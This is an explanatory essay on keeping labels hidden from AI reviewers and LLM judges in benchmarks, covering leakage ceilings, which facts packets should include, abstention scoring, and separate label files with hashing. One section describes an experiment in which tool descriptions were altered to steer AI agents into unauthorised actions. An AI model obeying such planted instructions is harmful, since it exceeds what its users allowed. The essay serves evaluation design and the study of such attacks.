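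How well a validation test detects a leak also depends on whether the judge sees items one at a time or in pairs. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which the flawed packets have 100, 200, 300 words and so on, up to 10,000, and each sound packet is 20 words longer than its flawed partner. A judge who sees both packets in a pair can always identify the sound one by picking the longer. A judge who sees one packet at a time, and calls it sound if it is longer than some fixed cut-off, can be right for at most 101 of the 200 packets. Investigators who tested these packets singly would find almost no leak, and that result would be badly misleading if the reviewer then saw the packets in pairs.

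Chen and colleagues' range of 55% to 67% for public labels comes from four of the five sets, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses rather than comparisons between pairs.

| Label set | Kappa, items shown singly | Kappa, items in pairs | Accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
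| MT-Bench | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.068 | – | – |

Chen and colleagues say that these sets look sound when their items appear singly but leak when they appear in pairs. Their figures don't support this very well. The text compares kappa for single items with percentage accuracy for pairs, and a kappa of 0.30 looks much smaller than 67.4%. When both are measured in kappa, two of the sets are easier to predict in pairs and the other two are harder. They also describe MT-Bench as moving from the cleanest set to the leakiest, but its single-item kappa was already the second highest of the five. The invented pairs show that presentation can matter a great deal, but in these sets it seems to have mattered less, and not always in the same direction.

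In RewardBench, an attempt to remove one clue to the label seems to have created another. The benchmark contains pairs of responses, one marked as better. According to Chen and colleagues, its creators required the better response to be no longer than the other, so that a judge couldn't succeed by favouring long answers. The requirement can't have held throughout, because the better response is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, but a judge that always picked the shorter response would still be right 59.7% of the time.

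MT-Bench doesn't fit the theory well. Its labels are votes by people who compared two responses, so they depend less on how the responses were produced, yet they were the easiest to predict from surface form in pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that their definition may be incomplete or that people may really prefer longer answers on this task, but they can't tell which is right. For contrast, they also tested a set whose labels came directly from how each item was produced, and there the programs picked correctly in 99.6% of pairs. That set is an extreme case, and some of the same researchers built it.

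All these programs were trained on labels from the same set they were tested on, whereas a reviewer being tested normally hasn't seen any of those labels. When Chen and colleagues trained a program on one set and tested it on another, kappa fell to 0.157 and 0.109 in the only two combinations that allowed the comparison, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to a single set. A high score from such a program shows that a clue exists, but a reviewer would still need to know or guess what the clue means.

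Chen and colleagues designed, but did not run, an experiment that would have shown how much these clues inflate a judge's score. Three annotators would have labeled a replacement set by reading single sentences in shuffled order, with no indication of their source. The plan was to compare judges' accuracy on this set and on the provenance-inherited one, and to compute the validation power of both, but this would have taken another round of human annotation. For the public sets, the results table gives the programs' agreement but no human figure to subtract it from. The abstract also reports that two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways to instructions to be accurate, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not done.

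### When the scorer knows how an item was made

A scorer can also distort a benchmark by using information about an item's origin. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found this problem in their own earlier experiment on AI agents that use software tools. Some agents received ordinary descriptions of the tools, and others received descriptions altered to steer them into unauthorised actions. A program then classified each agent's actions.

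The program took as input a flag that depended on which descriptions the agent had received, and it could record an "attack success" only when the flag was on. If two agents did the same authorised work, the program could count one as benign and the other as successfully attacked. Ahmed and Abbas call this treatment leakage because the result depended directly on the treatment whose effect it was supposed to measure. The program had passed its software tests, but one of them was based on the same mistaken assumption.

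In one study, researchers checked for this problem by keeping the record of behaviour fixed, changing only the information about the treatment, and classifying the record again. Any change in the result must come from the treatment information. When they switched off the treatment flag across their 180 distinct requests, 31 "attack success" labels changed. They then wrote a new classifier that never receives the treatment information.

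Passing this check doesn't prove that a classifier is sound. An earlier step in the software might use the treatment information to compute another value and store it as if it described behaviour. The check would hold that value fixed along with everything else and miss the leak.

Ahmed and Abbas also had two people independently classify 96 of the records without seeing the treatment, the model's identity, the old labels or the new classifier's answers. The reviewers agreed with each other on all 96 and disagreed with the new classifier on four. These were the records that the new classifier had already classified as interpretable, and it had put 89 of them in a single class, so many were probably easy and the perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody outside the project verified the blinding. The four disagreements are still useful because they concerned where to draw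 the line between classes, which hiding the treatment cannot settle.

Investigators can run the same check on a reviewer benchmark by giving the packet for a sound study the file name and source field of a flawed one, then sending it to the reviewer again. The facts relevant to the verdict are unchanged, so the verdicts should differ no more than they do when the reviewer reads an identical packet twice. Making the same swap on a completed review and rescoring it would show whether the scorer is affected.

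### The side-channel ceiling

Huang and Yang ask how well a classifier could possibly do if it saw only certain features of an item. They put all the items that look identical on those features into one group. A classifier that applies a fixed rule to the features has to give every item in a group the same answer, so it must get some wrong if the group contains more than one label. Choosing the best answer for each group gives the highest balanced accuracy that any such classifier could reach:

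ceiling = (1/*K*) × Σ over groups of the largest value of (*n* in the group with a label ÷ *n* in the whole set with that label)

Here *K* is the number of labels. In the length example, the groups are the packets under 1,000 words and the rest, so the ceiling is ½ × (34/50 + 34/50), or 0.68. A fixed rule that uses only whether a packet is under 1,000 words can score at most 68%.

For internet connections, Huang and Yang used features such as the sizes and directions of the first 20 chunks of data, which an eavesdropper can observe even when the contents are encrypted. In some benchmarks, the creators recorded a whole session with one application and gave every connection in the recording, including any background traffic, that application's label. The ceilings for these benchmarks ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, compared with 0.90 to nearly 1 for benchmarks whose labels were based on evidence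 about each connection.

The second group's tasks may have been easier, so Huang and Yang also labelled the same 123,000 connections in CipherSpectrum in two ways, by the website the browser was visiting and by the server it contacted. They measured how often connections that looked identical had different labels, on a scale where randomly shuffled labels score about 1. For the 73,373 connections to servers other than the visited site's own, the score was 0.42 with website labels and 0.02 with server labels. The connections were the same, so the difference came from the labels. Neither kind of label is wrong, though, because they answer different questions.

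If a classifier supposedly limited to certain features scores above the ceiling for those features, it may have received other information, or the researchers may have calculated the score on different items or in a different way. Huang and Yang checked three published evaluations for such scores and found none that they could attribute to the labels. In one case, a score remained above the ceiling after they matched the items, perhaps because sequence numbers in the data served as hidden identifiers.

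A score above the ceiling means something different in a reviewer benchmark, where the reviewer is supposed to use more than length. Our reviewer with the 80% score must have used something besides the 1,000-word cut-off. This could have been the run counts or another clue that nobody had thought to include in the calculation.

The ceiling is most useful for coarse features. If every packet had a different word count and the investigators grouped packets by exact count, each packet would form its own group and the ceiling would be 100%. That would only mean that someone with a complete list of word counts and labels could look up every case. For features this detailed, a better test is to fit a rule on some packets and score it on others.

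### Clues that belong to the case

Some features predict the label because they are part of what makes a case valid or invalid. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a system reads the facts of a criminal case and ranks earlier judgments by relevance. It tested a rule that puts judgments with the same criminal charge first and uses ordinary keyword matching to order the rest. On one benchmark, LeCaRDv2, the rule closed 99.2% of the gap between keyword matching and the best trained system tested. On an earlier version of that benchmark it closed 84.3%, and on a third benchmark the best trained system did clearly better than the rule.

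The 99.2% at least partly reflects a legitimate link between charge and relevance. The guidelines for LeCaRDv2 reserve the highest relevance ratings for cases that share the key elements of the crime, which largely determine the charge, so the charge predicts relevance almost by definition. Lawyers also have good reason to look for cases with the same charge. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the trained systems relied on the charge. But when they compared only judgments with the same charge, the best system's advantage over keyword matching fell from 0.103 to 0.026 on the benchmark's scale, which runs up to 1. Most of its advantage therefore came from separating one charge from another, and the rest from finer distinctions between cases.

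The run counts in the tuning case raise the same difficulty. A program that only compared the two counts would match the labels on both the flawed study and its clean control. The run counts are the reason for the label, so this isn't label leakage. But if every study with unequal counts is labelled invalid, a reviewer can succeed without understanding why the counts matter. To test that understanding, the investigators would need to include some sound studies with unequal counts, such as one whose baseline was already well tuned.

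## Which facts must the reviewer still be given?

Investigators who worry about leaks can also remove too much. Suppose they delete both run counts from the packet in the tuning case because they think the counts come too close to giving away the label. The seeded flaw was a change to one of those counts, so the flawed study and its clean control are now identical. A reviewer who gives both the same verdict will be wrong about one of them.

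### One package, two approved plans

Waks and Glocker make a general argument about this kind of missing information. They ask whether someone who reads only the output of a computational study run by an AI agent can tell if the agent did what people had approved.

A package of results might lack an item, such as a file of scores on a second test set. If the study's plan requires that file, the package can't support the study's claim. If the plan makes the file optional and the study has met every other requirement, the same package does support the claim. A reviewer who receives the package without the plan has the same input in both cases. A reviewer who follows a fixed rule must therefore give the same verdict in both, and one who answers partly at random has the same chance of each verdict in both. Neither can reliably tell the cases apart, and Waks and Glocker add that abstaining may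 be the appropriate response.

Suppose the reviewer rejects this package with probability *p*. They are right with probability *p* under the strict plan and 1 − *p* under the lenient one. If the plans are equally common, their expected accuracy is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ for any *p*, so a more capable model would do no better.

Waks and Glocker also describe a plan for 24 runs, of which only 20 succeed. A reviewer who sees only the 20 reported results may find nothing wrong with them, and would have to know about the 24 to ask what happened to the other four. The baseline's 5 runs in the tuning case could also be what remains of a planned 50. That would be a different fault from never trying more than 5, and the reviewer would need the plan to tell which happened.

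### Eight pairs and eighteen models

The package with mismatched seeds and budgets, which seventeen of eighteen models flagged, was one of 16 in Waks and Glocker's test. Each model read all 16 packages, one at a time, and could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain. That gave 288 judgements:

| Packages | Judgements | Defect reported | Called clean | Abstained | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
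| Faulty | 144 | 104 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Sound | 144 | 1 | 74 | 63 | 6 |

Six of the eight faults left a contradiction inside the package, such as a claim about the outside world backed only by internal evidence. Between 16 and 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Only two models flagged the package with no statement of how the researchers had split their data, and only one flagged the package without a required results file. These two packages account for 33 of the 40 times a model missed a fault.

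A simple program that compared each package with its approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that this doesn't make the program a better reviewer, because it had the plan and applied a rule written for the particular fault, while the models had neither. They also wrote all the cases, and the 288 judgements are repeated readings of eight pairs, not independent examples. They propose comparing programs and models that are given the same information, but they haven't done so yet.

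The pattern fits their argument about missing plans, but the instructions to the models may also explain part of it. The instructions listed an undeclared data split as a defect to look for, which implied that a study should declare its split. The models were also told that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect, and to abstain when the package was insufficient. A model that found no split had no way to determine whether the researchers had never declared one or the investigators had filtered it out. The missing results file fits the two-plan argument more closely, because the models had no list of the files this study required.

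When a write-up omits a detail, investigators can state the omission in the packet. A reviewer can reason from "The write-up does not describe how the researchers split the data," whereas a blank could mean several things.

All 18 models flagged the package in which the executed configuration didn't match the approved one. Waks and Glocker had left digests in that package, which are short codes computed from a file that change when the file changes. The models could compare the approved configuration's digest with the executed one's, so they had enough of the plan to notice the departure.

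### When a reviewer should abstain

If a benchmark accepts only "valid" or "invalid", a reviewer has to guess whenever the packet lacks the facts needed to decide. Investigators can let reviewers abstain and include some cases where abstaining is correct. The tuning study could have three packets: one reporting 50 runs for the new method and 5 for the baseline, one reporting 50 for each, and one omitting the counts. The correct response to the third is to abstain. A reviewer who calls it invalid because machine-learning researchers often neglect their baselines has no evidence about this study, even if that generalization is true.

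Abstentions complicate scoring. The models in Waks and Glocker's test gave a verdict in 179 of the 288 judgements (62%), and 178 of those verdicts (99.4%) were right. Claude Fable 5 gave verdicts on 14 of the 16 packages and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 3, and neither made a mistake, so accuracy alone would rank them equal. Counting every abstention as an error would penalise models for following the instructions. A fairer report would give both the share of cases decided and the accuracy on those cases, and would separate packets with enough information from those without.

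The scoring rule also affects how often a reviewer should guess. If a correct verdict earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong verdict instead loses three points, a reviewer who is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 75%. Investigators can choose a penalty that reflects the harm a wrong verdict would do in practice, and should tell reviewers what it is.

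Reviewers' reasons matter more when packets are incomplete, because a reviewer can flag many faulty studies just by objecting to everything. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests LLM judges on a deliberately incomplete record and scores each finding by the judge's stated reason, since a judge can easily raise a flag for the wrong reason.

### Two questions about each item

The first guess was to show reviewers whatever an honest write-up would state. That doesn't cover an approved plan kept in a separate file, or a reply the authors wrote after the first reviews. For these, investigators can ask whether a reviewer in the real setting would know the information before deciding, and whether they themselves derived the label from it.

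The packet should include the facts a journal reviewer would have, because the score is meant to estimate how well the reviewer being tested would do that job. Leaving out such a fact makes the test harder than the job, so a low score is weak evidence of how that reviewer would perform. Facts that journal reviewers wouldn't have stay out of the packet because they would make the test too easy.

A "yes" to the question about the label is not enough reason to withhold an item, because that rule would exclude the run counts, which lead to the label only if someone applies a standard of fair comparison to them. But if an item states someone's verdict, and the investigators copied that verdict into the label, the reviewer can copy it too. The benchmark should withhold such an item even if reviewers in the real setting would have it.

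Asking where the label came from also helps investigators handle the items they withhold. If the label depends on something the reviewer won't see, investigators need to check that the rest of the packet still supports the label. If it doesn't, they should accept an abstention or drop the case.

| Item | Would a real reviewer know it? | Did the label come from it? | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved protocol | Depends on the setting | Yes, if the flaw is a departure from it | Yes, if real reviewers have it |
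| Tuning budgets | Yes, from an honest write-up | Yes, by applying a standard | Yes |
| Later replication | No | Possibly | No |
| Flaw identifier | No | It states the label | No |
| Authors' rebuttal | Only after the first round of review | Sometimes | Not if it supplied the label |

A reviewer of a clinical trial can often look up the registered protocol, but a reviewer of a machine-learning paper may have no approved plan to consult. A benchmark for machine-learning reviewers should therefore leave the plan out. The label "departed from the approved plan" is then fair only if the paper itself reveals the departure.

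Reviewers should see a later replication if their task is to say whether a claim is true given everything known today. If they are judging the study as it stood on submission, the replication should be withheld, but then a label of "invalid" needs support from the study's methods as well as from another team's failure to reproduce the result. A replication designed to detect a real effect 80% of the time will miss it the other 20%, so some labels based only on failed replications will be wrong. Even when the original finding was a fluke, the original researchers may have done nothing that a careful reader could criticise.

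A flaw identifier such as "budget_mismatch" attached to one packet is part of the label. A general list of possible flaws sent with every packet doesn't show which studies are flawed, but it still makes the task easier. Investigators should include one only if reviewers in the real setting would work from a similar checklist.

### Labels taken from authors' replies

The rebuttal is the hardest of the five items to sort. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used rebuttals to label 800 claims that reviewers made about 84 conference papers. A typical claim might be that a paper contains no ablation study, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. The task is to decide whether the paper supports the claim.

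Two language models labelled each claim using the discussion between reviewers and authors, and a person resolved their disagreements. The team then repeated the procedure using the paper instead of the discussion. The models under test receive the claim and either the whole paper or passages from it, but never the authors' reply.

| Label | Claims, judged from the discussion | Claims, judged from the paper |
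|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partially supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Not determined | 84 | 359 |

The two sources gave the same label to 175 claims, or 21.9%. Two unrelated sets of labels with these totals would match on about 163 claims, so kappa is roughly 0.02. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 as a subset with especially reliable labels, because the sources drew on separate evidence. But agreement is so close to chance that most of those matches could be coincidences.

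Authors know things their papers leave out, which could explain much of the difference in the last row. If a reviewer claims that the baseline had little tuning, the authors might reply that they ran it only five times. The reply settles the claim, but a model that has only the paper should answer "not determined", and the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

When the models worked from retrieved passages, their best accuracy against the rebuttal labels was 32.4%, while answering "partially supported" every time would have scored 38.8%. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to scattered evidence and to claims that need interpretation. They point out that supplying the whole paper didn't solve the problem. Poor retrieval is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models would still lack any information that appears only in the rebuttal.

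They also had people label 300 of the claims by hand, and 271 of these labels matched the automated ones. They present this as support for both sources, but it can't support both, because two sources that each matched 271 of the hand labels would agree with each other on at least 242 claims, and these two share only 175 in the entire benchmark. The automated labels in this check were "not determined" for 38 of the 300 claims, a proportion much closer to that of the rebuttal labels than to that of the paper-based ones.

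Authors also have a stake in how a claim is judged. *PEERISPECT* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by largely the same team, counted a reviewer's claim as supported if the author explicitly agreed with it. An author who conceded a doubtful criticism to please a reviewer would therefore make it count as supported.

A benchmark of first-round reviewing should hide the rebuttal and base its labels on what can be determined from the paper. A conference official who decides after the rebuttals would normally read them, so a benchmark of that decision should include them, and its labels would then have to come from a source other than the rebuttals.

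### Relevant to the task, or merely informative

The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) addresses the same problem in crime laboratories. It defines information as task-relevant if an analyst correctly applying an accepted method needs it to draw conclusions about the question at hand from the physical evidence under examination.

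A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because a curved surface can distort it. The examiner doesn't need to know that the suspect confessed. The confession may well be good evidence that the suspect left the print, but weighing it takes no skill with fingerprints and is a job for the police and the jury. The commission says the examiner also doesn't need to know that a second examiner found a match on another item from the scene, because that match, though it concerns fingerprints, doesn't help anyone compare the two prints being examined.

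The document's appendix puts this in terms of probability. Let *E* be the features of the prints, *P* the proposition that the suspect left the print and *NP* the proposition that someone else did. Information is relevant if it could help the examiner assess p(*E*|*P*) or p(*E*|*NP*), the probability of seeing those features under each proposition. Bayes' theorem shows what this excludes:

odds of *P* after the examination = odds of *P* before × p(*E*|*P*) ÷ p(*E*|*NP*)

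Suppose a fingerprint's features are 100 times as likely if the suspect left the print as if someone else did. A confession might raise the odds before the examination from 1 in 10 to 10 to 1, but the examiner's figure would still be 100. Learning that the surface was curved could change that figure. Telling a reviewer that 80 of the 100 studies in a benchmark are flawed is like telling the examiner about the confession. It improves the reviewer's guesses but doesn't help them judge whether 5 runs were enough.

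The main text defines relevant information as only what is necessary, while the appendix includes anything that could help. The appendix's definition suits a review packet better, because a careful reviewer would want to weigh some facts that may not be strictly necessary for a verdict, such as a note that the baseline's settings came from earlier work.

The commission's standard also excludes some things that people in the real setting know. Examiners sometimes hear about confessions, for example, and the commission wants laboratories to prevent this. Many journal reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the names don't help anyone assess the tuning. Investigators should leave the names out if they want to measure skill at judging methods, but include them if they want to predict how reviewers will behave at such a journal.

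The information an analyst needs can change during a case. A DNA analyst doesn't need the suspect's profile while interpreting the sample from the crime scene, but does need it afterwards to compare the two. Laboratories can handle this through staged disclosure, showing information in a fixed order and recording each judgement before revealing more.

### Why a grader needs the answer key

A grader is given the answer key. To test the grader itself, investigators would hide a different label, such as a person's verdict on whether the review matched it.

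Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how LLM judges perform without a key. People marked 1,200 answers that language models had given to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Five models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one right and one wrong. They did this with no reference answer, with one they had generated themselves and with one that people had written or corrected. These are the kappas between GPT-4o and the human markers:

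| Reference answer | All questions | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers improved grading on questions it could solve, but seem to have worsened it on those it couldn't. The overall figure of 0.64 doesn't show this difference. The human reference made the most difference on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, where a grader without an answer key is also least useful. Newer models would get fewer of these questions wrong, but they would have the same problem with harder questions.

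The human markers saw the same human references as the models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from both relying on the same source, and an error in a reference could mislead both without lowering their agreement.

Investigators should check reference answers before giving them to a judge, because the answers can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 references in MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. The team also tested judges with deliberately wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges' agreement with people was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones.

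*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares giving a judge a reference answer with giving it the background knowledge needed to assess a response. On 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage arises because a correct response repeats it, so the judge can match the two. When a benchmark tests the reviewer's skill, the background knowledge corresponds to the facts the reviewer should see, and the reference corresponds to the label that should stay hidden. A grader may have both, and adding the reference to the knowledge raised balanced accuracy by 0.051.

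The same paper concludes that references help when only one answer is acceptable and hurt when many are. The evidence for harm is weaker. In a test on 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary flagged more error-free sentences, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133).

There are many good ways to review the same study, so the answer key in a reviewer benchmark should describe the flaw rather than give a complete sample review. For the tuning case, the key should include the fact that the baseline had 5 tuning runs while the method it was compared with had 50, the reason this makes the comparison unfair, and what a review must mention to earn credit. With a sample review as the key, a grader might mark down a correct review for raising different minor points or putting the main one differently.

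## How is the separation built into a benchmark?

The simplest way to store a benchmark is in one table, where each row holds a case's facts and its label. Before a test, someone deletes the columns that reveal the answer and sends the reviewer the rest. One forgotten column can ruin the test, and the mistake may go unnoticed because a reviewer who has seen the answers appears to be very accurate. It is safer to store the labels separately from the material reviewers receive from the start.

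### Two records and a scoring join

The investigators begin by storing two records for each case. The first holds what the reviewer may see:

| Packet record | |
|---|---|
| Case | K7Q2 |
| Claim | The new method scored higher than the baseline |
| Tuning runs, new method | 50 |
| Tuning runs, baseline | 5 |

The second holds what only the investigators know:

| Label record | |
|---|---|
| Case | K7Q2 |
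| Label | Invalid |
| Reason | Unequal tuning |
| Seeded flaw | Baseline's runs cut from 50 to 5 |
| Clean control | M3XD |

The two records share only the case identifier. The program that builds packets can open the first file but not the second, which holds the labels, so a bug in that program can't expose them.

The reviewer's verdicts go into a third file. When all of them are in, a scoring program matches the verdicts to the labels by identifier, an operation called a join:

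| Case | Verdict | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7Q2 | Invalid, the baseline was barely tuned | Invalid, unequal tuning | Correct |
| M3XD | Invalid, the test set was too small | Valid | False alarm |

Because the join happens at the end, the people running the sessions never need the labels. Without the labels, they can't tell which answers are wrong, so they can't choose to rerun those sessions.

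Matching answers to labels by identifier also prevents misalignment. Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases in random order, half of them valid, and the program pairs answers with labels by position. If the answer to case 10 is missing, the program compares the answer to case 11 with the label for case 10, and every later answer is also off by one. A perfect reviewer would be marked right on the first nine cases and about half of the remaining 90, for a score of roughly 54, which the investigators could easily mistake for a lack of skill. Before scoring, the program should therefore check that each identifier appears exactly once in each of the three files.

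### Choosing the fields

Investigators can build a reviewer's packet by removing forbidden fields or by copying permitted ones. The two methods give the same result until someone adds a field. If a colleague adds an "edited_by" column, a program that removes forbidden fields will send it to the reviewer, while one that copies permitted fields will leave it out.

A public table of AI-written peer-review comments shows how easy it is to overlook a column. Each row contains a comment on a paper and a judgement about whether the comment is fair, given what the paper claims. One comment asks whether a method works on tasks other than mathematics, and its label calls this clearly unfair because the paper makes no claim about other tasks. The table has 28 columns. If investigators wanted a new reviewer to judge the comments afresh, they could sort the columns like this:

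| Columns | What they hold | In the packet? |
|---|---|---|
| text | The comment | Yes |
| validity, label, rationale | Whether the comment is fair, the type of unfairness, and the reason | No |
| claim_evidence_used | Facts about the paper that support the rationale | No, show the paper's claims instead |
| n_annotators and 12 columns of votes | Judgements by four people | No |
| sample_stratum | The group a row belongs to | No |
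| variant_id, run_id, reviewer_id, prompt_condition, prestige_tier, los_condition | How the comment came about, including the model that wrote it | No |
| item_id, paper_id, segment_id | Identifiers | No, replace with a random one |

Someone deleting forbidden columns would certainly remove "validity" and "rationale", but they might keep "sample_stratum" because it sounds like a sampling detail. In many rows its value is "all_clearly_unfair", which reveals that the label is "clearly_unfair".

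The column of evidence is harder to judge. Its entries are facts about the paper, for example that it doesn't claim to apply beyond mathematics, and a reviewer needs facts like these. But each entry was chosen because it supports the label, so a reviewer who saw only these entries would see a one-sided selection. The packet should therefore draw on the paper itself.

The votes don't always match the label. In one row the label is "clearly unfair" while the most common answer among the four people is "valid". Investigators using this table would have to choose whether to score against the label or the most common vote, and hide both.

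Only one of the 28 columns can go into the packet unchanged, and it isn't enough on its own, because nobody can judge whether a comment is fair without knowing what the paper claims. The investigators would have to add the paper's claims from another source, using the earlier test of what a reviewer in the real setting would know.

A list of permitted fields doesn't control what is written inside them. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built benchmarks that other models then tried to solve. In one set of tasks, the solver had to decide whether authors had answered a reviewer's criticism. The evidence files were supposed to contain neutral tables and figures, but one included a note that a table lacked two models the reviewer had asked for. The solver therefore didn't have to find the omission by reading the table.

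An LLM judge checking the benchmark's quality found the note. Li and colleagues observe that the solvers' scores could not have revealed it, because a leaked answer and an easy task both produce near-perfect results. Someone therefore has to read the packets, or at least a sample of them.

Software can help with this reading. When the agent revised a benchmark, it could see feedback on how earlier solvers had done, and text from that feedback could end up in files that the next solvers would read. Li and colleagues used a program to flag numbers and long phrases that were new in the public files and also appeared in the feedback. A similar program could compare packets with the label file. In the tuning case, it would flag "50" and "5", which belong in both, so a person or a judge would still need to check each match. Li and colleagues likewise use the flags only to advise a judge, who decides.

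### Identifiers, order and pairs

Random identifiers stop a reviewer from inferring anything from a case number. They have to be random rather than computed from the original file name. A computed code looks just as meaningless, but anyone who guessed that the file was called "tuning_07_edited" could compute the same code and confirm the guess.

Next, the investigators shuffle the cases so that reviewers can't infer the labels from the order. Shuffling programs usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same shuffle. Anyone with the seed and the original order could undo the shuffle, so the investigators should keep the seed hidden with the labels.

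Splitting pairs keeps a reviewer from finding a seeded flaw by comparing the two versions of a study. With human reviewers, the investigators can make two sets of cases, each with one member of every pair, and give each person only one set. They can toss a coin for each pair to decide which set gets the flawed version. If a set of 50 always had exactly 25 flawed studies, a reviewer who knew or guessed this could keep count and work out the last few cases. With coin tosses, the number will typically differ from 25 by three or four, so counting won't help much.

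An AI model can review both members of a pair if the sessions are separate and share no memory. Starting a fresh session for every packet also stops the model from carrying over guesses about which flaws the investigators tend to plant. A model that found unequal tuning in three studies in a row in a single session would probably check for it in the fourth.

Some sessions will fail for technical reasons, so the investigators need a rule for handling them before testing starts. Li and colleagues rerun attempts that end in a server error or a missing record, and don't count them as wrong answers. Whoever decides whether a session failed shouldn't know the label, because knowing that an answer is wrong makes it tempting to blame the software.

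### Freezing and hashing

Before collecting any verdicts, the investigators freeze the packets, prompts and labels. They also compute a hash of each file, a short code like the digests in Waks and Glocker's packages. If a packet's hash is the same after the test, the reviewer received the packet that the investigators had approved.

Freezing the prompt prevents investigators from leaking label information through prompt edits. Suppose they run a reviewer, see that it missed several tuning cases, and add "compare the tuning budgets" to the prompt. The reviewer scores higher on the second run, but with an instruction the investigators derived from the labels.

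Even prompt changes unrelated to the labels can inflate a score if the investigators keep whichever version scores highest. Suppose ten prompts would each give 70% accuracy in the long run. On 100 cases, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will average about 77%. Scores on the same cases would tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation would be smaller. Investigators can avoid the problem by developing the prompt on other cases.

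Freezing the labels prevents investigators from quietly changing a label to agree with a reviewer. If they later find a label was wrong, they can correct it in a new version and report both scores.

Investigators may want to publish a hash of the label file in advance so that outsiders can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. They should hash the whole file, because if each label had its own hash, a reviewer could identify the label by computing the hashes of "valid" and "invalid" and comparing. With 100 cases, half of them valid, there are about 10²⁹ possible lists of labels, far too many to try. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing makes guessing impractical for small benchmarks too.

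A hash only shows that two files are the same. It doesn't show when someone made the first file, unless they published it or gave it to somebody else. Even a carefully frozen packet can contain the answer.

### A blind packet with 2,335 cases

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) used much of this procedure on a related task. An AI system read a claim with some evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, failed to establish it or was mixed. The 2,335 cases came from three public datasets: AVeriTeC (fact-checks of real-world claims), CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) and SciFact (scientific claims). Other researchers had already created the labels.

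The packets contained the claim, the name of the dataset, general information about the field, the evidence, the four possible answers and a rule for deciding which claims to send back to an author. They left out the correct answer, the original dataset's label, the labels on individual pieces of evidence, the number of votes for each label and a measure of how much the voters disagreed. The vote counts and the disagreement measure matter because a close vote would suggest that the evidence was mixed.

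The system processed the cases in 47 batches of about 50. After the run, Chen, Yu and Wang checked the number of rows, the order of the claims, and the hashes of the prompts and predictions. The first two checks catch lost or displaced answers, as in the example of the missing case. The hashes show whether the prompts and predictions still match the recorded versions. The researchers joined the labels to the predictions only at scoring. The system was right in 67.6% of cases, compared with 38.5% for answering "supports" every time.

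Two features of the packets may still have revealed something about the labels. One is the name of the dataset. The evidence supports 24% of the claims from AVeriTeC, 43% of those from CLIMATE-FEVER and 41% of those from SciFact. A system that had learned these proportions could make better guesses, and it could also rule out "mixed evidence" for SciFact, which has no such label. Deleting the name would hardly help, because the evidence takes a different form in each dataset. Comparing the system with simple guessing within each dataset is more useful. Chen, Yu and Wang report the system's accuracy for each dataset (84.4% for AVeriTeC, 58.7% for CLIMATE-FEVER and 85.3% for SciFact), but they give the guessing baselines only for all the cases together.

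The other feature is the choice of evidence for the CLIMATE-FEVER claims, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark. Chen, Yu and Wang used the labels on individual sentences to decide which sentences to include, then deleted those labels, but they don't explain the rule they used. If they kept mainly sentences that annotators had marked as supporting or contradicting the claim, then claims with missing evidence might have noticeably shorter packets. The system did worst on this dataset, so it probably didn't gain much from any such clue. Still, a permitted-field list can't catch this kind of leak, because the labels affected which sentences went into a permitted field.

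The batches are another possible weakness. If the system read 50 cases in one session, it could compare them. A separate session for each case would have prevented this but required 2,335 runs instead of 47.

Chen, Yu and Wang acknowledge that the datasets are public, so the system's underlying model may have seen the labels in training, even if they are hidden during the test.

### Isolated judges

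Sometimes reviewers' verdicts must be hidden from one another. Li and colleagues used five LLM judges to assess each benchmark that their agent produced. One judged whether the benchmark measured the intended ability, and the others judged its correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. Each judge worked on its own physically isolated copy of the material and saw none of the other verdicts. Without this isolation, the first judge to finish could have influenced the other four, and five matching verdicts would have been little more informative than one.

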